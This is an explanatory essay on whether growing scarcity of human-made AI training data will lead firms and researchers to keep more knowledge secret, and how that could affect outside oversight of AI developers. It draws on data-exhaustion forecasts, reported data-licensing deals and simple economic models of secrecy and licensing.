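# Will scarce training data make firms and researchers more secretive, and would that weaken outside oversight of AI?

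## What data is scarce, and how secrecy could reach AI oversight

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and other material that people made. For years developers could collect most of what they needed from the public web at little cost. They have now used much of what is there and want material that isn't on the web, such as a company's internal email or a record of how a banker builds a financial model. People who hold such material may stop sharing it. If enough of them do, the regulators, auditors and researchers who check AI systems from outside could lose information they depend on.

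That worry rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Some kinds of new, useful, human-made data are scarce relative to what AI developers want.
2. Scarcity raises the value of unique data, meaning human-made data that a rival cannot get or recreate cheaply.
3. Holders of unique data respond with secrecy: they keep more information from the public, whether or not the law protects it.
4. That secrecy deprives overseers of information they need.

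Any of these can fail on its own. Developers might run short of text but fill the gap with machine-made data, so that existing files gain little value. Owners of valuable files might sell them to everyone who asks. Companies might keep their records from the public but still show everything that matters to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy could also grow for reasons that have little to do with data, such as competition, lawsuits or fear of hackers, so proof that AI companies disclose less than they used to would not, by itself, show that scarce data is the reason.

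### What models learn from

A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers, its parameters. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one, about 0.8 English words on average) over trillions of tokens of text, and software adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. In post-training, developers shape particular skills and behaviour with smaller, more carefully chosen material. A model with many parameters and too little text starts to memorise its examples and gets worse at predicting text it has not seen, which researchers call overfitting.

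Early language models were trained mostly on public text. Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages, accounted for around 80 percent of the tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*. Anyone can download it for free, so it gives no developer an advantage.

Private work records are the documents, emails, chat messages, support tickets and call transcripts that people produce while doing their jobs. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) says that data brokers now ask companies for these records.

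Developers also pay specialists to make expert demonstrations to order. For example, OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples (Forethought, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026). Finished spreadsheets are easy to find, but an AI agent has to learn the steps of making one, and records of those steps are hard to find.

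Finally, competitors cannot scrape user interactions, meaning the prompts and corrections that people type into AI products. ChatGPT users alone sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, according to OpenMined.

### How long public text will last

The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated when a single training run would use a dataset as large as the whole usable stock of public human-written text. Their median estimate is 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

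To estimate the supply of training text, Villalobos and colleagues started with the part of the web that search engines index, which holds about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that, after removing duplicates, 10 to 40 percent of it was good enough to train on. They then multiplied the remainder by up to five, because models can benefit from training on the same text more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

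For demand they averaged two projections. One extends the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other works from computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and a developer gets the best model for a given C at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the first formula gives

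D = √(20C/6).

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens, which is roughly all the data available. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute is growing around fivefold a year. At that pace, the hundredfold gap would close in a little under three years, which again points to 2028.

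The formula is based on the assumption that developers want the best model for a given amount of training compute. Many of them instead train smaller models on much more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on ten times the "optimal" ratio of tokens to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text would run out by 2027 if five times the optimal ratio became the norm, and by 2025 if a hundred times did.

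The forecast of when text will run out calls for some caution because it has changed before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They pushed the date back after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating data did less harm than people had thought. Developers had learned to use more of the existing text, and they may do so again.

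People still use the 2024 interval, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) quotes it. Outsiders can hardly test it against current practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest models. There is much less doubt that compute is outgrowing the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at about 3 percent a year, while the compute that developers use for pre-training quadruples. Yet as recently as June 2026, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) said only that pre-training is "likely to enter" a regime where data is the limit.

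### Substitutes for new human text

The easiest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which up to about four passes over the same data caused almost no loss in quality, but after that fresh data was worth more.

Better training methods can also get more out of the same data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing. When ordinary methods overfitted, they penalized large parameter values much more strongly and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Together, these changes produced results that ordinary methods would need about five times as much data to match. Xu and colleagues got a further gain, worth about 1.3 times the data, by also training on text with random words blanked out. Both teams worked at small scale, with models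 of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and 200 million tokens is about a millionth of the stock in question. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that the savings persist with more data, but they have not shown this at the relevant scale.

AI systems can generate synthetic data to train other AI systems, but how well this works depends on the stage of training. For pre-training, Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for exhausted human text. Mixing synthetic data with human text sped up training, sometimes five- to tenfold, but did not produce a better final model than human text alone. Purely synthetic training has worked for small models and narrow tasks. Results are much more encouraging in post-training, where research from 2025 found synthetic examples useful for fine-tuning, long documents and reasoning.

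Stanford HAI also stresses cleaning and selecting data. It cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that achieves "comparable" results to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth of the parameters. "Comparable" is generous, since Olmo 3 got 78.1 percent and Grok 4 got 92.7 on the one test whose scores HAI charts, a school mathematics competition. Still, the Olmo team came that close with far fewer tokens than the leading models use, which suggests that a lot of scraped text adds little to performance.

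Meanwhile, people are writing a smaller share of new web text. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of webpages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship.

### Where the shortage is now

Scarce training data has not stopped AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra went to the top of Epoch's combined index of AI capabilities in September 2026 with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Forethought thinks that limited web text held progress back in 2025, compared with a world that had more of it, but that new techniques, above all reinforcement learning, made up the difference.

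In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This changes which data developers want. They need tasks, realistic software in which to attempt them, and a reliable way to tell success from failure. A computer can often check work in mathematics and programming, so AI can produce much of its own practice material in those fields. It is harder to check automatically whether a negotiation went well or a research plan showed good judgment.

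Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer can lack quantity (more of what it already has), quality (better examples of the same skills) or coverage (skills its data does not show at all). The projections for public text concern quantity, while much of the current buying is for quality and coverage. Those shortages are uneven. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as acutely short. Some knowledge has never existed as data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article from July 2026, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that too much of what AI research requires is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says the number of top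 specialists available to hire is also limited.

Google outbid a rival in August 2026 for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). If each message averaged 100 tokens, they would total 60 billion tokens, or one part in 5,000 of the public stock. The records must therefore be attractive for what they show about people at work, rather than for their volume.

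OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes access to private data, concludes that AI has not run out of data, because it has used less than 0.01 percent of what exists. That figure counts data of every kind, useful or not, so it doesn't show how much could improve a model. But OpenMined is right that the shortage is limited to the public web, and most of the remaining data is held by particular people or organizations.

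Two founders told Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, that training environments cost four to five times as much when one developer buys them exclusively. The buyer seems to be paying to keep rivals out, but the higher price may also simply compensate a seller who could have had four or five customers. There is even less evidence of a premium for work records, and MIT Technology Review noted that no company has released tests comparing them with the alternatives.

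Spending is another rough gauge of data scarcity. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the top laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and that they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. By July 2026, according to Transformer, the companies were spending billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing. Spending on internal data work narrows that gap. Newsroom America reports that brokers cite more than $45 billion for private data in their pitches, but brokers have a commercial interest in a high figure. By the more conservative figures, data has become expensive but still costs the companies less than computing.

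### What a holder of knowledge can do with it

A company, laboratory or individual expert with valuable knowledge has four basic options. They can publish it in return for credit or influence. They can patent an invention, disclosing how it works in exchange for a temporary right, usually lasting 20 years from filing, to exclude others from using it. They can license the knowledge in confidence, letting chosen parties use it under a contract that forbids passing it on. Or they can keep it secret and use it alone. The law protects knowledge as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its holder takes reasonable steps to guard it. Licensing it in confidence need not end that protection.

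Patents protect inventions, and raw data generally does not qualify. United States law limits patents to processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and an archive of emails or a table of laboratory readings is none of these. The European Patent Convention excludes presentations of information as such. An inventor may be able to patent a new method of collecting or cleaning data, but the patent would not cover the data itself. Copyright can cover the wording of a document, but not the facts in it. Even if data could be patented, a patent would be unattractive because the holder would have to publish the data that rivals lack.

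An owner could in principle license the same dataset to many developers, since using data does not use it up. But buyers cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible, a problem that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call the verification paradox. Keeping the data secret avoids this problem but brings in no licence fees.

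### Who checks AI developers from outside

Outside oversight means checks on AI developers by people they do not control. Regulators can demand documents and, under some laws, test models. Third-party auditors examine a model or its developer with more access than the public has. Independent researchers test released models and study public datasets. Some also do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. Journalists work from interviews, documents and leaks. Courts can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit.

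Secrecy would affect these people differently because they need different information. A regulator with inspection powers can use material that the public never sees. An academic who wants to know whether a model was trained on the questions in a safety test needs the training data, or help from someone who can search it. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models in 2025, and Stanford HAI links missing code to outsiders' difficulty in reproducing results, auditing development and checking safety claims. But developers write this code themselves and would have reasons to guard it even if human text were unlimited.

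## The case that scarce data will make knowledge more secret

Companies guarded valuable information long before language models existed, so anyone who blames scarce data for new secrecy has to show that it gives people a reason to withhold what they would otherwise have published or discussed freely. The best argument for this starts with an old problem in economics and adds more recent ideas about how AI changes the value of know-how.

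### Why information is hard to sell

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that markets handle information badly partly because a buyer can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then the buyer "has in effect acquired it without cost." This is Arrow's information paradox, and the verification paradox that makes datasets hard to sell is one case of it.

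Copying information costs almost nothing, so after the first sale any buyer can pass it on and end the seller's monopoly. Without legal protection, owners can keep the monopoly only by keeping the information to themselves and using it. Arrow thought this was wasteful and might not benefit the owners much either, since other people may be better at exploiting the information.

Buyers who can't inspect information before buying it may offer the average price for information of that kind. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the result: owners of the most valuable information leave the market, average quality falls, and buyers offer still less. Suppose three companies have archives worth 10, 20 and 60 to an AI developer, and each would sell for 80 percent of its archive's value. The developer can't tell the archives apart and offers the average, 30. The owner of the best archive wants 48 and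 withdraws. The remaining two archives are worth 15 on average, but the owner of the better one wants 16 and withdraws too. The developer ends up with the least valuable archive, and the other two stay private even though the developer and their owners would have benefited from a sale.

Arrow observed that businesses acquire useful information as a by-product of ordinary work, and that others can get it only with special effort. The email archives and support tickets that AI developers now want are by-products of this sort. Returning an archive after training doesn't undo the transfer, because the developer still has the trained model.

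Arrow noted that property rights would solve the problem, because the owner could show the information to a buyer and still charge for its use. Patents do little to protect raw data, but *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) lists trade secret law among the known solutions to Arrow's paradox. Arrow doubted that any law could protect information completely, because using information reveals part of it, employees take it to their next job, and it is hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

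Buccafusco and colleagues also show that overseers face a similar paradox. They imagine a music streaming service whose secret algorithm may only match songs to listeners' moods, or may also reduce what the service pays musicians. A judge can't tell whether the public should see the algorithm until somebody has analysed it, and courts and agencies often lack the resources to do that. So if scarce data leads to more secrets, overseers can't just request the harmful ones.

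### When the buyer gives away the knowledge

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, reversed Arrow's paradox in *The Reverse Information Paradox*, an essay he posted on X in July 2026. Arrow's seller has to reveal knowledge to make a sale, but Nadella argues that a buyer of AI has to reveal knowledge to get much use out of it. Companies hand over know-how as well as money, and the better they want a model to work for them, the more they have to tell it.

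Nadella uses the word "exhaust" for the know-how that escapes. It consists of the prompts people write, the tools that AI agents use and especially the corrections people make when the model is wrong. Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft decisions on damage claims. An experienced adjuster rejects one draft because it leaves out a repair that houses of that age nearly always need. The adjuster has never written this rule down, but the correction contains it. A provider that collected thousands of such corrections could train a model to do the adjuster's job and sell that model to the insurer's competitors.

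In the past, know-how like this was safe because it was hard to write down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that nobody can gather all the local and unspoken knowledge in an economy in one place. They think AI weakens that argument because it can extract such knowledge from transcripts and other records of people at work, and computers can then copy it at almost no cost.

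Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a café chain. As long as only the local manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, the business does best if the manager also owns the café, because owners have more reason to learn about their customers. Once head office can record that knowledge, it may be more efficient for head office to own every café, provided that running them together brings large enough gains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use their model to predict bigger firms and less local control, and the model does not include secrecy. But a manager who sees this coming has an obvious reason to withhold what they know when head office starts recording it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI still does poorly on rare cases and on skills such as reading a face, so some kinds of know-how are more exposed than others.

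Nadella has a commercial interest in the argument. He proposes a "trust boundary" around a company's data, AI records and customised models, which nothing crosses without consent, and advises companies to make sure they can switch between AI models. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* points out that Microsoft sells products for all of this, and that in 2024 about half the data chiefs in one survey had paused or restricted Microsoft's own Copilot assistant over the same fear. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, notes that Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has made a similar complaint and that Palantir also sells a remedy. Nolan finds the complaint more surprising from Nadella, since Microsoft has put billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies he is warning about. Still, these statements are better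 evidence of what Microsoft and Palantir think customers fear than of what AI developers take.

The contracts are a bigger problem for Nadella's argument. Under its business terms, updated in January 2026, OpenAI does not train on customers' data by default. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid the company from training models on customer content. If the insurer had bought a standard business product from either company, the adjuster's corrections would not be available for training by default.

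Some data from customers' use of AI can still reach developers. Business customers who send feedback through one of OpenAI's developer tools agree to let the company use it to improve models, and people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts have to opt out if they don't want their conversations used. An employee who pastes work into a personal account could therefore give OpenAI information that the employer's contract would have protected. Nadella is also right that the rules are lopsided. Developers train on the public web, yet Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to use its service to train competing models without its approval. And since customers can't easily check what a provider does with their data, some may avoid sharing it even if the contract protects it.

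### Models that create new knowledge

AI developers may soon have more discoveries of their own to protect. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) distinguishes models that share existing knowledge from models that create new knowledge, and expects developers to sell the two kinds differently.

A knowledge-sharing model learns from human judgement, so it rarely does better than the best human experts. It is useful because it gives people access to what others already know, as when a lawyer asks it a medical question. Collecting the knowledge is expensive but passing it on is cheap, so the developer does best by selling to as many people as possible.

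A knowledge-creating model learns from tests against reality, such as whether a program runs faster, and can find things that no human knew. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres. Cunningham argues that new knowledge is worth far more to its owner if no one else has it. A trading strategy, for instance, may stop making money once competitors adopt it.

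Cunningham gives a simple model of this. L people each have one day of labour and make the same product. The best recipe needs c₁ days of labour per unit and the second-best needs c₂. The owner of the best recipe hires everybody else, pays them what they could have made with the second-best recipe, and earns

profit = (1/c₁ − 1/c₂)(L − 1).

Suppose there are 101 people, and each person can make two units a day with the best recipe or one with the second-best. The owner of the best recipe hires the other 100, pays each of them one unit and keeps one unit per worker, for a profit of 100. Total output is 202 whether or not the owner publishes the recipe, but publishing it reduces the profit to zero because everyone can then make two units on their own.

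In the model, output is the same whether or not the owner publishes, but only because the owner can hire everyone. Arrow's assumption that the owner may not be very good at exploiting the information is more realistic, and in that case secrecy reduces output as well.

Cunningham expects developers to use new discoveries themselves or license them to partners, instead of letting every customer use the technology that produces them. There was little sign of this in early 2026. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January that licensing and agreements based on intellectual property would "share in the value created." Some readers feared that OpenAI wanted a share of its users' discoveries. The company replied that Friar meant partnerships that large organisations had asked about, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

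In February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that OpenAI could pay for a drug company's use of AI in return for royalties, but said it had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). Albergotti (2026) predicted in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* that the idea would fail.

A developer could go further and keep its best model for itself. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this might be profitable for a company with a narrow lead, which could use the model to build products that its competitors can't match. It would also probably destroy the company's income from selling access to its models, and Altman has disavowed the idea. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* notes that the leading models are close in ability, so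 customers get most of the benefit. If a rival sells a model nearly as good, a developer that withholds its own loses customers and protects little.

Cunningham's argument is also only loosely connected to scarce data. A developer would want exclusive rights to a valuable discovery even if human text were unlimited. The connection is closest in fields such as biology, where a model may make no progress without new experiments and can't work out a company's unpublished laboratory results by thinking for longer. But Cunningham adds that many fields that seemed to need endless data turned out to have a simpler underlying structure, which makes thinking more useful. Firms can also hold exclusive rights without secrecy, and Cunningham expects them to rush to patent what AI discovers.

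### The argument and its weak points

Together, these ideas form an argument with five premises. If all five are true, scarce data will lead people to keep secret some of what they would otherwise have made public.

1. *AI developers will pay more for data that nobody else has.* Once a model can learn judgement from records of people at work, those records are worth more than when they just sat in an archive. The best objection is that developers may find substitutes, as they already do in mathematics and programming.

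2. *Much of the extra value depends on being the only one with the data.* If every developer trains on the same claims files, none of them gains an advantage in insurance. Yet an owner might earn more from five buyers who pay 30 each than from one who pays 100. Hedoin, in *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era*, replies that even when knowledge is cheap to share, its producers may need to exclude people in order to get paid. That is true, but Hedoin's main example is academic publishing, where traditional journals exclude only those who don't subscribe.

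3. *The owner can't sell the data without risking control of it.* This is Arrow's paradox, and technology may weaken it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which buyer and seller leave the negotiation to AI agents inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that outsiders can't look into or tamper with. The agents can examine an invention and agree a price without exposing the seller to theft. If the invention is too valuable for the hardware to protect fully, the seller can reveal part of it, which is still better than revealing nothing. This deals with inspection before the sale, but a buyer who takes the data away afterwards can still leak it.

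4. *Secrets last long enough to be worth keeping.* *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) supports this premise: a company that controls the relevant data makes it harder for others to reverse engineer its product or invent the same thing independently. On the other hand, AI makes imitation easier. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective worries that people will stop showing unfinished work now that stealing an idea takes so little effort. The same tools could help a competitor rediscover a secret, and then hiding it would protect the owner for less time.

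5. *The owner would otherwise have made the knowledge public.* Here the argument is at its weakest. The insurer never published its adjusters' corrections, and companies don't normally publish their internal email. If the insurer puts its AI work behind a trust boundary, its AI provider learns less, but journalists and academics lose nothing they had before. The premise is much more plausible for researchers, who usually publish their results, and for people who used to share advice and computer code online for free.

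The fifth premise matters most for oversight, because outsiders lose access only if they would otherwise have received the information. The fourth premise can be quantified.

### When a secret is worth keeping

AI can make a secret more valuable and also make it leak sooner. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how these effects compete.

A secret earns its owner p a year for as long as it stays secret. The leak rate, λ, is the chance per year that it gets out, whether through copying, reverse engineering, departing staff or independent discovery. The owner also discounts future income at a rate r, because money now is worth more than money later. Income that arrives in t years is therefore worth e^(−rt) of its face value today, and the chance that the secret survives that long is e^(−λt). Adding up all future income gives

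value of secrecy = ∫₀^∞ p e^(−(r+λ)t) dt = p/(r + λ).

The risk of a leak reduces the value of a secret in the same way as a higher interest rate would.

Suppose a company has unpublished laboratory results that earn it $10 million a year. It discounts the future at 5 percent a year, and the leak rate is 10 percent a year, so the secret lasts ten years on average. Keeping the results secret is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.10), or about $66.7 million. Publishing them would bring a one-off gain of $70 million, perhaps by attracting customers and good recruits, so the company does slightly better to publish.

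Then AI developers become interested in the results, and their value as exclusive training data adds 2 a year. Secrecy is now worth 12/0.15, or 80, so the company keeps its results to itself. But if AI also helps competitors work out the results on their own, doubling the leak rate to 20 percent, secrecy is worth only 12/0.25, or 48, and publishing is again the better choice.

The company's decision changes easily because it started close to the break-even point. At the original leak rate, secrecy is more profitable than publishing if the secret earns more than 10.5 a year. With the extra training income included, publishing pays more once the leak rate rises above about 12 percent. A secret that earned 30 a year would be worth keeping in all three situations, and one that earned 3 would not be worth keeping in any of them. Scarce data therefore changes the decisions only of owners who were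 nearly undecided, and we can't tell from the model how many of them there are.

Owners can also reduce leaks. If the company could bring the leak rate back down from 20 to 10 percent, it could spend up to 1.5 a year on protection and still do at least as well as by publishing, since (12 − 1.5)/0.15 is 70. When AI makes secrets easier to lose, some owners will publish, but others will protect their secrets better, as Nadella advises.

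The model leaves out the option of selling the data and fixes the reward for publishing at 70. AI could well reduce that reward, for instance if people read a chatbot's summary of the results and never find out who produced them. Secrecy could then become the better choice even if AI developers paid nothing for the data.

### What the view predicts

If scarce data is making people more secretive, those with work records, laboratory results or expert solutions should become more guarded than those in fields where AI can make its own practice material. If both groups become equally guarded, ordinary competition is a more likely explanation. Mathematics does not fit the scarcity explanation well. Computers can check much of the work, yet Terence Tao warned in September 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026) that mathematicians may stop sharing promising research directions. He worries that others will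 use AI to reach the result first, which could happen however much training data there was.

If scarce data makes owners more secretive, they should also start to withdraw material after AI developers begin to want it, and withdraw the most where developers offer the most money. Only material that used to be public, or that its owners would normally have published, counts as evidence. A company's refusal to sell its email archive doesn't count, because the archive was already private.

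Prices can also test this argument. If it is right, developers should pay much more for exclusive data than for shared access to the same data, and owners should often accept those offers. If most owners of valuable data sell to several developers instead, exclusivity matters less than the argument implies.

AI developers will probably keep more of their discoveries to themselves, or license them to a few partners, for commercial reasons. Hedoin cites Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public as an example of a restriction made for security, so it doesn't support this prediction.

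The last prediction, which comes from the leak rate, is that secrecy will grow most where outsiders can't easily copy or rediscover what the owner knows, such as the results of a ten-year medical study. It also implies that owners will publish sooner or spend more on protection where AI lets a competitor reproduce a secret within months. If they do neither, the model has left out something important.

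## The case that scarce data will be sold and pooled

When AI developers offer more for a company's records, the company has more reason to guard them but also more reason to sell. Unlike most goods, records stay with the seller after a sale and can be sold again to other buyers. Economists who start from these facts expect scarce data to spread, at least among firms that can pay for it.

### What firms gain by sharing data

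*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) bases its argument on data being nonrival, which means any number of firms can use it at once. Ideas are nonrival too, but Jones and Tonetti think data is easier to keep from others. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, whereas a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who uses it.

Their simplest model has N firms that make self-driving cars, each with ν workers. A firm's output is Y = D^η ν, where D is the data it can use and η measures how much data matters. Each unit of output, such as a mile driven, also produces one unit of data. The data a firm can use is

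D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y,

where x is the share of its own data that it uses, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it gets, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Putting this into the equation for output gives

Y = ([αx + (1 − α)x̃N]^η ν)^(1/(1−η)).

Suppose there are ten firms, η is 0.1, α is 0.5 and every firm uses all its own data. The expression in square brackets rises from 0.5 if no firm shares data to 5.5 if every firm shares all of it. Full sharing therefore lets each firm produce about 31 percent more with the same workers.

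Firms may still refuse to share data, because selling it helps competitors improve, and one of them may take the seller's customers. Jones and Tonetti show that this fear of "creative destruction" can lead firms to hoard data even when society would gain a lot from wider use. In their example, software that diagnoses skin cancer would work best if it learned from every hospital's images, but a single hospital may not earn enough from selling its images to make up for the risk.

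The outcome changes if the people whose behaviour produces the data own it. A patient doesn't have a business that competitors could threaten, so the patient can sell the same images to every interested hospital and developer, and holds back only to protect privacy. In most of Jones and Tonetti's numerical examples, individual ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. But they assume that individuals can't commit to selling to only one firm. If individuals could, a firm might pay them for exclusive rights, and it would matter much less who owned the data at the start.

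*Is data nonrivalrous*, a critique from the CGO, an American policy research centre, objects that a firm like Tesla might organise its data in such a particular way that Uber's and Waymo's would be useless to it. In the simple version of the model above, this means setting α to 1, which removes the gain from sharing but doesn't leave the equation undefined, contrary to what the CGO thinks. The objection does affect the size of the gain. If α is 0.9 instead of 0.5, full sharing raises output by about 9 percent in the ten-firm example. An insurer's claims files may teach a model a lot about insurance and very little about anything else, so the case for sharing is strongest among firms that do similar work and therefore compete with each other.

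### What AI developers have bought

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled a list of AI data deals from 2020 to 2025, using public announcements, company filings and press reports. Buyers of large collections usually paid a fixed fee for access over a limited period. Buyers often paid by the item for books, music and video.

| Material | How the buyer pays | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp journalism, to OpenAI | Fixed fee | More than $250 million over five years |
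| Reddit posts, to Google | Fixed fee | $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith articles, to OpenAI | Fixed fee | $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins books | Per title | $5,000, half of it to the author |
| Independent music | Per track | €0.30 to €2 |
| Video footage | Per minute | $1 to $4 |

Buyers also commission new material. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data, had annualised revenue of $450 million from this kind of work. Some companies instead give people a free chatbot in exchange for the right to train on their conversations.

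Most of the licences were non-exclusive, so the owner could sell the same collection to several developers. In the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, for example, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple each agreed to pay the picture library Shutterstock for the use of its files, initially for $25 million to $50 million apiece, according to the Reuters investigation *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that exclusivity raises the price, and they give News Corp as an example. Still, most owners chose to sell widely, which counts against the prediction that they would accept a premium to deal with only one buyer.

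These deals are weaker evidence about how firms will treat secret data, though, because anyone could already look at Shutterstock's pictures or read Reddit. The sellers were charging for permission and convenient access, so selling to a second buyer didn't reveal anything the first had kept secret.

### The market for company records

Private work records are a better test, and sales of them have grown quickly. Protege, an American broker that helps companies work out whether their data is fit to sell, has handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026, more than triple the $30 million reported for 2025 or part of it. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, gives the $30 million as the figure for 2025, while iFeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives it as the figure for the same part of 2025.

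Many of the known sellers are companies that have closed. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups wind down, began offering data sales in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. One founder got about $25,000 for a crypto start-up's code and expected around $15,000 more for its files and messages. SimpleClosure expects to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, which would be about $65,000 a deal.

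In the largest known sale, Google bid $10 million for Spirit Airlines' records at auction and Mercor bid $7.5 million, according to *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026). The records included emails, chat messages, marketing materials, audits, presentations and financial databases, but no passenger profiles. If the emails and chat messages accounted for the whole price, Google paid less than two cents for each.

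Spirit's administrators ran an auction with one winner, although two companies wanted the data and it could have been copied for both. Selling each a copy would have raised more money if both had been willing to pay over $5 million without exclusivity. Nobody outside the auction knows whether they would have paid that much.

Brokers also approach companies that are still in business. Pitches seen by WIRED mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one email mentioned a possible $2 million, Newsroom America reports. One person involved said that selling such data would become a more common source of revenue than advertising, though brokers have an interest in promoting that view. Mercor looks for start-ups that have closed or are being bought. Eight days after the software company Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code history,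 documents and meeting transcripts, according to iFeng. Warmly turned down that offer and three others.

Prices in China suggest that a record's value depends heavily on what it contains. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that model developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $140 to $420) for a single record of how somebody used an application. A record of a complete piece of work can sell for around 10,000 yuan. Such records cover much more than a chat message does, but the gap between hundreds of dollars and two cents is still very large. Huxiu also reports that the founder of a profitable application company was tempted to sell its data after a friend at DeepSeek suggested giving up on products and selling data instead.

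Huxiu also describes two practices that could slow the market. Developers have started testing whether the data they buy improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers that sold them messy data. Some buyers also reportedly insist on exclusive rights. If that became normal, even data sold at a high price would reach only one developer.

### When a licence is worth more than a secret

In the earlier example, a company's unpublished laboratory results were worth 12/(0.05 + 0.10), or $80 million, as a secret. The company could also sell a confidential licence. This brings in a yearly fee f, but each person who can see the results is another person who can leak them, so the leak rate rises by an amount δ. Then

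value with a licence = (p + f)/(r + λ + δ).

Suppose an AI developer offers the company 3 a year to license its data. Without the licence, the company's total is 12/0.15, or 80. If the licence raises the leak rate by 0.02, the total is 15/0.17, or 88.2, and the company sells. If it raises the leak rate by 0.05, the total is 15/0.20, or 75, and the company keeps the data to itself. The break-even point is an increase of 0.0375.

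Rearranging the formula shows that the company should sell if f/δ is larger than the present value of its secret. In the first case f/δ is 150, which is above 80, and in the second it is only 60. If one licence is worth selling, then so is the next one on the same terms. Five licences that each pay 3 and each add 0.02 to the leak rate would bring the total to 27/0.25, or 108. In practice the fee would probably fall as more developers got the same results, so the company would eventually stop selling licences.

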